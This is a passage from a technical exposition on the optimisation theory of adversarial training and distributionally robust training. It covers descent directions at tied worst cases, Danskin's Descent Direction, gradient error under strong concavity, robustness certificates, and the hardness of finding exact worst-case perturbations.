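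The vector (1, 0) is the shortest one in the convex hull of the two gradients, which here is the segment from (1, 2) to (1, −2). This choice works in general. Let g₀ be the shortest vector in the hull of the gradients at all the maximisers. For any other vector v in the hull, moving from g₀ a little way towards v cannot produce a shorter vector, which requires g₀ · v ≥ ‖g₀‖². Therefore

```
φ′(θ; −g₀)  =  −‖g₀‖²
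```

and −g₀ is a descent direction unless g₀ is zero. It is also the steepest one. In any direction d of length 1, the slope of φ is at least d · g₀, which is at least −‖g₀‖. If g₀ is zero, φ has no direction of negative slope at all.

With two tied groups, the shortest vector gives g₁ a weight of g₂ · (g₂ − g₁) / ‖g₁ − g₂‖², clipped to [0, 1], and gives g₂ the rest. In the example, the weight on g₁ is 8/16, so each group gets half.

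### Getting closer while the loss rises

A step that raises φ can still move θ closer to a minimiser. If we restrict the example to θ₁ ≥ −1, φ has a minimiser at θ⋆ = (−1, 0). The step to (−0.1, −0.2) raises φ but reduces the squared distance to θ⋆ from 1 to 0.9² + 0.2² = 0.85.

This is how subgradient methods work for convex functions. The gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient of φ when L is convex in θ, so g · (θ − θ⋆) is at least φ(θ) − φ(θ⋆). Expanding the square gives

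```
‖θ − ηg − θ⋆‖²  =  ‖θ − θ⋆‖²  −  2η g · (θ − θ⋆)  +  η²‖g‖²
                ≤  ‖θ − θ⋆‖²  −  2η [φ(θ) − φ(θ⋆)]  +  η²‖g‖²
```

The distance to θ⋆ therefore shrinks for any step size below 2[φ(θ) − φ(θ⋆)] / ‖g‖². This bound is 0.4 at the origin in the example. The table shows the example with η = 0.1, where each tie is resolved by choosing the first group.

| Step | Parameters, one gradient at a time | φ | Parameters, shortest vector | φ |
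|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (−0.1, −0.2) | 0.3 | (−0.1, 0) | −0.1 |
| 2 | (−0.2, 0) | −0.2 | (−0.2, 0) | −0.2 |
| 3 | (−0.3, −0.2) | 0.1 | (−0.3, 0) | −0.3 |
| 10 | (−1, 0) | −1 | (−1, 0) | −1 |

Both methods reach the minimiser in ten steps. When the alternating method takes a step on the first group, the second group becomes the worse one, so the next step uses the second group's gradient. The two gradients average to (1, 0), which is the direction the shortest vector gives in a single step.

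The shortest-vector method eventually stays at (−1, 0), while the other keeps jumping between (−1, 0) and (−1, −0.2), where φ is −0.6. Summing the inequality over T steps shows that, in general, the lowest φ reached is within R²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2 of the minimum, where R is the initial distance to θ⋆ and G is the length of the longest gradient. More steps reduce only the first term, so the step size η must also shrink for the bound to approach zero.

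Several analyses of adversarial training use subgradients in this way. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) first reparameterizes a Gaussian model, because the loss is not convex in the mean and covariance. The gradient at any worst-case perturbation is then a valid subgradient. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) trains a linear classifier from θ = 0, where the classifier's output does not depend on its input. All perturbations therefore tie at the first step, and the proof uses a subgradient there.

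More recent work is consistent with this. *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) shows that the adversarial risk is strongly convex for squared loss, so from any point except the minimiser, some learning rate moves the model closer to the minimiser. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) studies a model whose updates push one quantity back towards a kink from both sides. It proves that this quantity stays bounded, another grows without limit, and the adversarial loss tends to zero for any fixed step size.

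These results all concern simple models. For neural networks φ is at best weakly convex, but a similar argument holds with a nearby target in place of θ⋆. Let θ̂ be the minimiser in the Moreau envelope, the point u with the lowest φ(u) + H‖u − θ‖², where H is the weak-convexity constant. Since u = θ is also allowed, φ(θ) − φ(θ̂) is at least H‖θ − θ̂‖². Putting this into the tangent inequality for weakly convex functions gives

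```
g · (θ − θ̂)   ≥   (H/2) ‖θ − θ̂‖²
```

for the gradient g at any maximiser. Unless θ is already stationary, a short enough step along −g brings the model closer to θ̂ and lowers the envelope. So Corollary A.2 is false for φ but true for its envelope. In the two-group example with H = 1, the bad step raises φ from 0 to 0.3 and lowers the envelope from −0.25 to −0.31. The argument assumes that L is smooth in θ, so it does not strictly cover ReLU networks.

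### How common ties are

In group-based training, the objective drives the model towards ties, although two computed losses almost never agree to the last digit. At an unconstrained minimum of φ, the shortest vector g₀ is zero, so some weighting of the worst groups' gradients cancels out. If only one group is worst, its gradient must be zero, and no small change to the model would help that group even if the other groups were ignored. This is unlikely when groups compete for the model's capacity. Once a second group's loss matches the worst one, training has to lower both losses together.

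There are exceptions. If one group's labels are so noisy that its lowest achievable loss is higher than every other group's loss, that group remains the only worst case. A network large enough to fit every example brings all the group losses to zero, so they tie, but the tie is harmless because the gradients also vanish.

A finite gradient step can also fail to lower φ near a tie. In the two-group example, φ is 0.1 at (0, 0.05), and the first group is the only maximiser. The gradient (1, 2) is now the true gradient of φ, yet a step of size 0.1 raises φ to 0.2. Only steps smaller than about 0.067 lower it, and that limit shrinks to zero as the starting point approaches the tie. Training with a fixed step size can therefore run into this problem even if exact ties have probability zero.

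In adversarial training, many different perturbations give nearly the same loss. Cevher's *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning* plots the perturbations that a search finds for one image from different starting points. The perturbations remain clearly separated, but their losses cluster around a value far above the loss on the clean image. The consequences of such near-ties depend on how well the search works.

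### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, published the refutation of Corollary A.2, with a counterexample in which the loss rises whatever the learning rate. They also proposed a replacement for the usual update, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which approximates the shortest vector:

```
find several maximisers z₁, …, z_m         (for instance by restarting PGD)
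gᵢ ← gradient of L(θ, zᵢ) in θ,  for each i
w  ← weights (wᵢ ≥ 0, Σ wᵢ = 1) that minimise ‖ Σ wᵢ gᵢ ‖
g₀ ← Σ wᵢ gᵢ
θ  ← θ − η · g₀ / ‖g₀‖
```

The third line is a small quadratic problem with m unknowns. Most of the compute goes to the first two lines, which need m searches and m gradients, compared with one of each in PGD training. The guarantee also depends on finding enough maximisers, because the loss may rise at any the search misses. In a batch of 128 images with two tied perturbations each, there are 2¹²⁸ combined worst cases, so m of them are a very small sample.

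Latorre and colleagues tested DDi on a synthetic problem with two parameters, where it gave better directions than PGD, and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. For CIFAR-10 they trained a ResNet-18, a common image network. To bring it closer to the theorem's conditions, they used smooth activation functions instead of ReLU units and left out BatchNorm, a layer that rescales a network's internal values using the statistics of each batch. Robust accuracy (accuracy on perturbed images) rose faster early in training with DDi and was more stable.

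But few people train such networks. Latorre and colleagues report that PGD training of networks with ReLU and BatchNorm still performs better, and that current theory cannot explain why. The early advantage shows that the choice of direction can matter in a network that suits the theory, but not that DDi is the better way to train a robust classifier.

A later experiment on text raises a further doubt. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, adapted DDi to language classifiers and at first saw a large gain. On a set of film reviews, an attack that replaces words with similar ones cut the ordinary model's accuracy to about 20%, while the DDi model was still 61% accurate. The DDi model was also almost 100% confident in nearly every prediction. Such attacks search for words whose replacement lowers the model's confidence, so they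 have no signal to guide the search when the confidence hardly moves from 100%.

Raina and colleagues removed this obstacle by dividing the model's output scores by a constant fitted to validation data, which makes the model's confidence realistic without changing any predicted class. They searched for attacks on the rescaled model and then tried them on the original.

| Training method | Mean confidence, unaltered reviews | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy under attack, after rescaling |
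|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.08% | 20.42% | – |
| Ordinary, normalised gradient | 99.96% | 53.03% | 21.36% |
| PGD | 97.56% | 26.70% | – |
| PGD, normalised gradient | 99.96% | 64.45% | 25.20% |
| DDi | 99.97% | 61.07% | 23.08% |

Most of DDi's apparent gain disappeared. Ordinary training showed a similar false gain once the researchers normalised its gradient (divided it by its length, as in the last line of the algorithm), so the false gain came from the normalisation, not from the choice of direction. This is probably because normalised steps do not shrink as the model fits the data, so the model's output scores keep growing.

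Raina and colleagues did not repeat the test on images, so the CIFAR-10 result may still be sound. A fair comparison on CIFAR-10 would give PGD the same normalisation and rescale both models before the attack.

### Why the missing descent may not matter

In the lecture with the |θ| example, Cevher remarks that in practice the lack of descent "does not seem to matter". This is a concession, since Cevher co-authored the paper that introduced DDi and had a reason to hope that it did matter. The remark also agrees with the steady fall in adversarial loss that Mądry and colleagues reported.

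The envelope argument is probably the main reason. Training can work even if some steps fail to lower φ, as long as enough steps move the model closer to better parameters, and the gradient at any maximiser provides such steps. In ordinary minibatch training, too, a step on a few examples often raises the loss on the full data set. PGD training also starts each search from a new random point, so an image with two worst cases is likely to contribute both gradients over several epochs, much as the groups alternate in the table of steps above.

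In adversarial training, averaging over images may help further. The objective is a mean of N separate maxima, one per image. If gᵢ is the gradient at the perturbation the search chose for image i, and g is the mean of the gᵢ, the slope of the objective along −g is

```
−‖g‖²  +  (1/N) Σᵢ  max over zᵢ⋆ of  g · ( gᵢ − ∇Lᵢ(θ, zᵢ⋆) )
```

where zᵢ⋆ ranges over the tied worst cases of image i. The second term is the damage from ties, and it is never negative. An image adds to it only if switching to another of its worst cases would reduce the gradient's component along g. When few images have ties, or when their tied gradients differ mainly in other directions, the first term wins and −g is a descent direction after all. Nobody appears to have measured the two terms in a large network, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

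Another possibility is that robust accuracy is not limited by how fast the training loss is minimised. In a CIFAR-10 comparison in the same lecture, a network trained with ten-step PGD reached 46.74% test accuracy under a ten-step attack at its best checkpoint, but only 39.90% at the end of training. A better descent direction helps little when further training lowers test accuracy. None of these reasons accounts for the advantage of PGD with ReLU and BatchNorm, which remains unexplained.

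Group DRO has less of this protection, because its objective is one maximum over a few groups, with no average to dilute a tie. In the two-group example, the sum in the formula above has a single term and gives −5 + 8 = 3, which is the slope at which φ rose. But the remedy takes little computation, because the maximisers are known and finding the shortest vector requires only one gradient per tied group.

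A penalty on the adversary's weights also removes the ties. With the penalised chi-square objective and equal group shares, the only maximiser at the origin in the example is (½, ½), and the gradient is (1, 0). In less symmetrical cases the penalised gradient differs from the shortest vector, but it is the exact gradient of the penalised worst-case loss, which has no kinks when the group losses are smooth.

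## Gradient error when the inner problem has a single smooth maximum

A penalty can leave the adversary with a single best choice, but gradient ascent stops slightly short of it, and Danskin's theorem covers only the exact maximiser. When the inner problem has a single smooth maximum, however, the gap between the loss reached and the maximum loss bounds the error in the gradient.

### From the inner gap to the gradient

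Suppose the uncertainty set Z is convex. The loss L(θ, z) is strongly concave in z, with constant μ > 0, if it lies below each of its tangent planes by at least a quadratic margin:

```
L(θ, z′)  ≤  L(θ, z) + ∂L/∂z · (z′ − z) − (μ/2)‖z′ − z‖²      for all z, z′ in Z
```

Let z be the maximiser z⋆ and z′ the adversary's approximate choice ẑ. The middle term is then zero or negative, because no permitted move away from a maximiser can raise the loss to first order. The inner gap ε is L(θ, z⋆) − L(θ, ẑ), so rearranging gives

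```
‖ẑ − z⋆‖  ≤  √(2ε/μ)
```

Now suppose that the gradient in θ changes with z at a rate of at most L_θz. (The subscripts distinguish such constants from the loss L.) Multiplying the distance by this rate bounds the gradient error:

```
‖∇L(θ, ẑ) − ∇φ(θ)‖  ≤  L_θz · √(2ε/μ)
```

The bound on the gradient error shrinks only as the square root of the gap between the maximum loss and the loss the search finds, so making the bound ten times smaller requires a gap a hundred times smaller. This is because the loss is flat near its peak, but the gradient in θ is not. A point some way from the maximiser can therefore have almost the maximum loss and still give a noticeably different gradient.

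The quadratic example L = θz − z²/2 has μ = 1 and L_θz = 1, and its maximiser is z⋆ = θ. Start the search at z = 0 and take ascent steps of size 0.5:

```
z ← z + 0.5 · (θ − z)
```

Each step halves the distance to the maximiser. At θ = 2, three steps give z = 1, 1.5 and 1.75. The loss at z = 1.75 is 1.969, which is 1.6% below the true worst-case loss of 2. But the gradient in θ is 1.75 instead of 2, an error of 0.25, or 12.5%. The bound is also √(2 × 0.03125) = 0.25, so no smaller bound holds in general.

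If each ascent step multiplies the distance to the maximizer by a factor κ < 1, it multiplies the loss gap by about κ². Because the gradient error scales with the square root of that gap, reaching a given relative accuracy in the gradient takes only about twice as many steps as reaching it in the loss.

### Strong concavity from a transport penalty

Sinha and colleagues obtain this case through their price γ on moving each data point. Once γ exceeds L_zz, the fastest rate at which the gradient of the loss in z can change (K in the earlier account of their method), the penalised objective is strongly concave with μ = γ − L_zz. Their Algorithm 1 is the usual loop with this inner problem:

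```
repeat T times:
    draw a training example x
    ẑ ← a point whose penalised loss ℓ(θ; z) − γ·c(z, x) is within ε of the maximum
    θ ← θ − η · (gradient of ℓ in θ at ẑ)
```

The inner search starts from x. The transport cost c does not depend on θ, so it affects the gradient only through the choice of ẑ. The quadratic example is a special case of this method, with loss θz, a single data point at x = 0, cost z²/2 and γ = 1.

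Strong concavity also stops the worst case from jumping. Sinha and colleagues prove that if the model moves a distance d, the maximiser moves at most (L_zθ/μ)·d, where L_zθ bounds how fast the gradient in z changes with θ. It follows that the gradient of the robust objective changes at a rate of at most

```
L_φ  =  L_θθ  +  L_θz · L_zθ / (γ − L_zz)
```

L_θθ is the corresponding rate for the original loss with the data held fixed, and the fraction accounts for the adversary's response. In the quadratic example, L_φ = 0 + 1 × 1/1 = 1, which is the exact second derivative of θ²/2. As γ falls towards L_zz, the fraction grows without limit, so the training steps have to become smaller.

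### An error that more training does not remove

Theorem 2 of Sinha and colleagues measures convergence by the size of the gradient, since the loss need not be convex in θ. Let F be the penalised worst-case loss averaged over the data distribution, Δ a bound on how far F starts above its lowest value, and σ² a bound on the variance of the gradient from one example. With the constant step size η = √(2Δ/(L_φσ²T)), the theorem states

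```
average over T steps of E‖∇F(θ)‖²   ≤   σ·√(8·L_φ·Δ/T)   +   2·L_θz²·ε / (γ − L_zz)
```

The first term goes to zero as T grows, at the same rate as in ordinary non-convex training. The second term is the square of the gradient error bound above, with μ = γ − L_zz. It does not contain T, and only a better inner search or a larger γ reduces it.

The quadratic example has such a floor if the search starts at z = 1 instead of zero. Three ascent steps then end at z = (7θ + 1)/8, which is also the gradient used to update θ. This gradient is zero at θ = −1/7, so training stops there, although the true slope of φ at that point is −1/7 and the minimum is at θ = 0. The inner gap at the stopping point is ε ≈ 0.0102. With both constants equal to 1, the floor is 2ε = 1/49 ≈ 0.0204, which equals the square of the true slope there. More training steps would not change the stopping point, but a fourth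 ascent step would move it to θ = −1/15.

The damage to the final loss can be milder than the square root suggests. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, consider losses that are convex in θ. The gradient g at an approximate worst case then satisfies the tangent inequality with a slack of only ε:

```
φ(θ′)  ≥  L(θ′, ẑ)  ≥  L(θ, ẑ) + g·(θ′ − θ)  =  φ(θ) − ε + g·(θ′ − θ)
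```

After T steps of suitable size, the worst-case loss at the averaged parameters exceeds the minimum by at most RG/√T plus the mean inner gap. Here R is again the initial distance to the minimiser and G bounds the length of the gradients. The gap enters this bound directly rather than through its square root, so a mean gap of 0.01 adds at most 0.01 to the final loss. The argument does not need concavity in z. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues expect the same conclusion near a local minimum of a non-convex loss, but they do not prove it. For neural networks, the proven guarantee is still the one on the gradient.

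### The price of the guarantee

The main cost is that the adversary must be weak. Sinha and colleagues use the squared distance as the transport cost in their experiments. This curves twice as fast as half the squared distance, so the condition becomes γ > L_zz/2. At the maximiser the pull of the loss balances the penalty, so the gradient of the loss in z equals 2γ(z⋆ − x). The data point therefore moves a distance

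```
‖z⋆ − x‖  =  ‖gradient of ℓ in z at z⋆‖ / (2γ)   <   ‖gradient of ℓ in z at z⋆‖ / L_zz
```

If L_zz is large, or if the only available upper bound on it is large, the adversary can hardly move the data. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues regard this as a serious obstacle for neural networks. They note that even the simpler constant that bounds how fast a network's output changes with its input is NP-hard to compute. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, known upper bounds on that constant are on the order of a million. They think a useful γ is far below L_zz, and that a γ large enough for the guarantee moves the robust objective back towards ERM.

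Sinha and colleagues verify the condition approximately by checking the second derivatives at the training points, which avoids the need for a global bound. They trained a small convolutional network on the MNIST set of handwritten digits, with γ at 0.04 times the average length of an image vector, or about 0.37. The inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images, and test accuracy was at least 99%. When γ was halved, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of the images. The condition is therefore attainable for small changes to simple images, which is consistent with the doubts of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues about larger networks and stronger adversaries. Sinha and colleagues describe their method as a heuristic for large perturbations, where it did worse than competing methods, especially against attacks that limited the change to each pixel.

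The guarantee also requires smooth networks, so Sinha and colleagues replaced ReLU units with exponential linear units (ELUs), which output t for positive t and eᵗ − 1 otherwise. In a test with two classes of points in the plane, one inside a ring and one outside it, the robust network with ELUs learned a symmetrical boundary, while the same procedure with ReLU units produced a lopsided one.

Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, and the iterative methods in the experiments used 15 ascent steps per example. Other forms of adversarial training take about as long, so the extra time comes from the inner search, not the guarantee.

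### The certificate

The penalty also yields an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which Sinha and colleagues call a certificate of robustness. Take any distribution P whose transport cost W from the data is at most ρ. Its expected loss is the penalised value, E_P[ℓ] − γW, plus γW. The first part cannot exceed the penalised maximum and the second cannot exceed γρ, so

```
worst-case loss within ρ   ≤   γ·ρ  +  average over the data of  max over z of [ ℓ(θ; z) − γ·c(z, x) ]
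```

This bound holds for every ρ and every γ ≥ 0, and for any model, however it was trained. For a given γ, it is exact when ρ equals the penalised adversary's average transport cost.

In the quadratic example with θ = 2 and γ = 1, the adversary moves the point from 0 to 2 at a transport cost of 2, and the penalised maximum is 2. At ρ = 2 the certificate is 2 + 2 = 4, which equals the true worst-case loss. At ρ = 0.5 the certificate is 2.5 and the true value is 2, while at ρ = 8 the certificate is 10 and the true value is 8. Sinha and colleagues found the same pattern on synthetic data and on MNIST, where the certificate was almost exact near the level of robustness achieved in training and looser elsewhere.

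The bound as stated applies to the observed data. To extend it to the distribution that produced the data, Sinha and colleagues add a statistical term that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples and grows with the complexity of the model. They concede that this term may be too large for security-critical uses, and they leave it out of their plots. The term is unnecessary for a fixed set of test examples, where the certificate also bounds the average loss when the adversary can move every example by a transport cost of up to ρ.

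An inexact search makes the certificate too low, because it underestimates the inner maximum. In the example with ρ = 2, stopping at z = 1.75 gives 3.969, below the true value of 4. Strong concavity bounds this gap. Maximising the right-hand side of its defining inequality shows that the gap is at most the squared length of the penalised objective's gradient in z, divided by 2μ. At z = 1.75 this bound is 0.25²/2 = 0.03125, and adding it to the certificate gives 4. Without concavity, the search gives only a lower bound on the inner maximum, so the result is not a valid certificate.

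### Three estimators of the gradient

A gradient estimate can also include the chain rule term for how the approximate worst case ẑ changes with the model parameters. This term is zero at an exact interior maximum but not at a nearby point, and including it can cancel most of the error from holding ẑ constant. *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum* (Ablin, Peyré and Moreau, 2020) compares three estimators for inner minimisation, and the same results hold for maximisation with the signs reversed.

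The analytic estimator is the gradient with ẑ held constant, as in the standard training loop. The automatic estimator treats ẑ as a function of θ and differentiates through every step of the search that produced it. The implicit estimator uses the second derivatives of the loss at ẑ to calculate how the maximiser changes with θ, without differentiating through the search.

To see why the correction helps, take one-dimensional θ and z, and write e for the error ẑ − z⋆. Let A be the mixed second derivative ∂²L/∂θ∂z and B the second derivative ∂²L/∂z². At an interior maximum ∂L/∂z stays zero as θ changes, so A + B·(∂z⋆/∂θ) = 0 and the maximiser moves at rate −A/B. To first order in e,

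```
error of the frozen gradient:     A·e
correction from the chain rule:   (−A/B) · (B·e)  =  −A·e
```

The two cancel, leaving an error of order e². The implicit estimator achieves this whenever B is bounded away from zero. The automatic estimator achieves it only if the derivative of the search's output converges to the derivative of the true maximiser, and the output can converge without its derivative doing so. Ablin and colleagues prove that the derivative does converge for gradient descent on a strongly convex problem, though slightly more slowly than the output.

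The table compares the estimators for a k-step search in which each step multiplies the distance to the optimum by κ. The operation counts are for a least-squares problem with m adversary variables and n model variables, and the last column is for the quadratic example started from zero.

| Estimator | Order of the error | Operations | Relative error after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic | κ^k | mnk | 0.125 |
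| Automatic | k·κ^(2k) | c·mnk, with c typically 2 to 3 | 0.016 |
| Implicit | κ^(2k) | mnk + m³ + m²n | 0 |

The last column is easy to check. Three steps give z = 0.875θ, so the frozen gradient is 0.875θ instead of θ. Substituting this z into the loss gives (θ²/2)(1 − 1/64), whose derivative is (63/64)θ. The implicit estimator adds the correction 1 × (θ − z) to z, which gives exactly θ because the second derivatives of a quadratic are constant.

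Six steps followed by a frozen gradient also leave an error of 1/64. Ablin and colleagues prove that, for their least-squares problem, the automatic estimator after k steps equals the analytic one after 2k. Because differentiating through the search at least doubles the computation and usually requires storing every intermediate point, they recommend the analytic estimator with more inner steps whenever the search converges at a fixed rate. In one of their experiments, which minimised a sum of transport distances, the automatic estimator was more accurate for a given number of inner steps, but it took about 3.5 times as long and was less accurate for a given running time.

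A slow inner search reverses this advice. If the search uses random samples and a constant step size s, the analytic estimator's error levels off at a value proportional to √s, and the errors of the other two at values proportional to s, however many steps the search takes. Ablin and colleagues also analyse a least-fourth-power problem, which is flatter at the optimum than strong convexity allows. There the analytic estimator's error falls as k^(−3/2) and the automatic estimator's as k^(−3).

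The implicit estimator is rarely practical for images. Even a small image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 pixel values, so the m³ term alone takes about 29 billion operations per image. The matrix of second derivatives can also be nearly singular. Ablin and colleagues found the estimator numerically unstable on the transport problem.

### Maximisers on the boundary

Ablin and colleagues' results on the automatic and implicit corrections all assume that the optimum is in the interior of the set. In adversarial training with a norm ball, the worst case usually lies on the boundary, where ∂L/∂z is not zero. The distance bound still holds there because it requires only that no permitted move raises the loss to first order. The frozen gradient still converges to the true one.

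The standard implicit formula fails on the quadratic example when z is again restricted to [−1, 1]. At θ = 3, the maximiser is z⋆ = 1 and the true slope is 1. The frozen gradient at z = 1 is also 1, but the implicit estimator gives 1 + 1 × (3 − 1) = 3. The estimator is wrong because it includes a term for the maximiser moving with θ, while the constraint holds the maximiser at 1. A correct version would have to include the constraint.

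Differentiating through projected steps can avoid this mistake. For example, at θ = 3, a step of size 0.5 from z = 0 reaches 1.5, and the projection moves it back to 1. The projected point's derivative in θ is then zero. But with the signed steps common in PGD, differentiating through the search has no benefit. The sign function is flat except at its jump, so the derivative of the search's output in θ is zero almost everywhere. The automatic estimator then equals the analytic one but takes longer to compute.

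When the maximum is on the boundary, the square-root bound can overestimate the gradient error. With θ = 3, stopping at z = 0.9 leaves an inner gap of 0.205. The bound then allows a gradient error of 0.64, but the actual error is 0.1. The loss still slopes upward at the boundary, so the gap grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary, not its square. In higher dimensions, the square-root relation can still hold for errors along the boundary.

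The length of the gradient in z is no longer a sign of convergence either. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, propose a measure that works in both cases, the First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC):

```
FOSC(ẑ)  =  max over z in Z of  (z − ẑ) · ∂L/∂z(θ, ẑ)
         =  r·‖∂L/∂z‖₁  −  (ẑ − x) · ∂L/∂z          when each pixel may change by at most r
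```

This is the largest gain from any permitted move under a linear approximation of the loss, and computing it takes only one gradient. If the loss is concave in z, this quantity is an upper bound on the inner gap. In the example, at z = 0.9, the bound is 0.1 × 2.1 = 0.21, just above the inner gap of 0.205.

Wang and colleagues prove a convergence theorem like that of Sinha and colleagues, with a bound that cannot fall below 2L_θz²δ/μ, where δ is the largest FOSC value allowed in training. They assume that the loss is strongly concave inside the ball, whereas Sinha and colleagues make the inner problem strongly concave by adding a penalty. The theorem is therefore weaker support for training real networks. When the loss has many peaks, FOSC is also zero at local maxima that are not the worst case.

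### How many inner steps to take

For the penalised method, the required number of steps depends strongly on γ. Suppose the cost is half the squared distance, so the curvature of the inner objective lies between γ − L_zz and γ + L_zz. With the fixed step size 1/(γ + L_zz), each ascent step multiplies the distance to the maximiser by at most

```
κ  =  2·L_zz / (γ + L_zz)
```

The contraction factor per step is 2/3 at γ = 2L_zz, so 15 steps leave at most 0.2% of the initial distance to the maximum. At γ = 1.1L_zz the factor is 0.95, and 15 steps may leave 48%. Reducing γ slightly when it is already near L_zz can therefore require much more computation for little gain in robustness, even though the inner problem is still strongly concave.

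Minibatch noise also limits how small the final error can get. For a strongly convex robust objective, Ablin and colleagues bound this error by one term proportional to the learning rate times the noise variance and another proportional to the squared error of the gradient estimate. At a fixed learning rate, making the inner error much smaller than the noise term brings almost no benefit. If the learning rate decays, the noise term shrinks and the inner error becomes the larger of the two. This is a reason to take few inner steps at the start of training and more towards the end.

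Experiments by Wang and colleagues support such a schedule, although their networks are not concave in the input. On CIFAR-10, they replaced PGD with single-step FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs, and the final network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout. They then tested a schedule that stops the search on each image once its FOSC falls below a threshold, and lowers the threshold to zero during training. With a large network, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 45.8% to 48.7%. The convergence theory explains why early precision is unnecessary, but not why it would reduce robustness. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to strong perturbations before it has learned useful features.

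*Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) compares training with one FGSM step to training with four PGD steps on ImageNet. Its convergence theorem, which also assumes strong concavity, has a separate error term for the inexact search. The networks were almost equally accurate under AutoAttack, a suite of strong attacks, at 36.02% with FGSM and 36.04% with PGD. An epoch took 1,109 seconds with FGSM and 1,960 with PGD. However, accuracy on unattacked images was lower with FGSM, at 58.02% compared with 63.75%, and FGSM training was less stable from run to run.

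## Inner problems with many local maxima

Adversarial training of a neural network rarely satisfies the strong concavity assumption. A network's loss usually has many local maxima as a function of the input, and gradient ascent climbs toward whichever one is uphill from its starting point. The search can therefore come very close to the worst-case loss and still return a gradient that points in the wrong direction.

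### Two peaks of almost equal height

Let the adversary choose a number z between −1 and 1, and let the loss be

```
L(θ, z)  =  0.995·z² + (θ + 0.005)·z
```

For θ near zero, this is a valley in z with a peak at each end:

```
at z =  1:    L = 1 + θ          gradient in θ = +1
at z = −1:    L = 0.99 − θ       gradient in θ = −1
```

At θ = 0 the worst case is z = 1, and the worst-case loss φ has slope 1, so training should lower θ. A search that ends at z = −1 misses the worst-case loss by 0.01, but the gradient there is −1, so the training step raises both θ and φ. If the lower peak were 0.999999 − θ, the inner gap ε would be one millionth and the gradient would still be wrong by 2. Strong concavity rules this out because any point with nearly the maximum loss must then be near the maximiser.

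*Towards a constructive framework for control theory* contains a version of Danskin's theorem for approximate maximisers that would also rule it out. The theorem claims that at any point whose loss is within ε of the maximum, the slope of L in any direction is within ε of the slope of φ. The two-peak loss meets the theorem's conditions and contradicts it, since with ε = 0.01 the slopes at θ = 0 are 1 and −1. The error is in the proof of the lower bound, which needs a search error that shrinks along with the step in θ but then allows a fixed error of ε. The upper bound is sound:

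```
φ′(θ; d)  ≤  max of  d · ∇L(θ, z)  over every z whose loss is within ε of φ(θ)
```

So a direction that lowers the loss at every near-worst case must lower φ. In the example, neither direction meets this condition at θ = 0, because each raises the loss at one of the peaks.

### Why the exact worst case is hard to find

A network of ReLU units can have far more than two peaks. Take positive numbers a₁, …, aₙ, all below 1, and let the adversary choose z₁, …, zₙ between −1 and 1. A network with one hidden layer can compute

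```
|z₁| + … + |zₙ|  −  |a₁z₁ + … + aₙzₙ|
```

because |t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t), which takes two ReLU units. Suppose this output is the score of a wrong class, so the loss rises with it. Moving any zᵢ away from zero raises the first part at rate 1 and lowers the total by at most aᵢ through the last term. Every one of the 2ⁿ corners of the box is therefore a local maximum, and gradient ascent ends at the corner with the same signs as its starting point.

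The output can reach n only at a corner where the last term is zero, which means the numbers aᵢ split into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a split exists is the partition problem, which is NP-complete, so finding the global maximum is NP-hard. This is a simple case of the hardness Sinha and colleagues proved for ReLU networks.

For the numbers 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, two of the eight corners reach the maximum of 3, so a random start finds it with probability 1/4. With thousands of inputs, no search can try every corner, but most corners are nearly as good as the best. A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 pixel values, and the root-mean-square size of the last term at a random corner is then below √3072 ≈ 55, less than 2% of n. The exact worst case can therefore be infeasible to find even though its loss is easy to approximate.

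### When the search always stays within ε

Suppose the search comes within ε of φ(θ) at every model that training visits. If the loss is convex in θ, the gradient g at the search's choice ẑ satisfies the tangent inequality with a slack of ε, as in the bound of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues:

```
φ(θ′)  ≥  φ(θ) − ε + g · (θ′ − θ)     for every θ′
```

A vector g with this property is called an ε-subgradient.

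Setting θ′ to a minimiser θ⋆ gives g · (θ − θ⋆) ≥ φ(θ) − φ(θ⋆) − ε. If the worst-case loss φ(θ) is more than ε above its minimum, the right-hand side is positive, so a short enough step along −g brings the model closer to θ⋆.

This happens in the two-peak example, where φ(θ) = 0.995 + |θ + 0.005|. The minimum is at θ = −0.005, and φ at θ = 0 is only 0.005 higher. A search that always gets within 0.01 of the inner maximum can return a gradient with the wrong sign only for θ between −0.01 and 0.

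The loss of a neural network is not convex in θ, but φ is often H-weakly convex. The inequality above then holds with an extra term, −(H/2)‖θ′ − θ‖², on its right-hand side. Convergence results for this case again use the Moreau envelope:

```
env(θ)   =  min over u of  φ(u) + H‖u − θ‖²
∇env(θ)  =  2H(θ − θ̂),     where θ̂ is the minimising u
```

A small envelope gradient means that θ is close to a nearly stationary point of φ. In the two-peak example with H = 1, θ̂ is −0.005 when θ = 0. The envelope gradient is therefore 0.01, but the gradient at either peak has length 1.

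The function φ(u) + H‖u − θ‖² is H-strongly convex in u, so its value at u = θ exceeds its minimum by at least (H/2)‖θ − θ̂‖². Combining this with the weakly convex inequality at θ′ = θ̂ gives

```
g · (θ − θ̂)   ≥   H‖θ − θ̂‖² − ε   =   ‖∇env(θ)‖²/(4H) − ε
```

To bound the envelope after a training step, substitute the old θ̂ into its definition at the new parameters:

```
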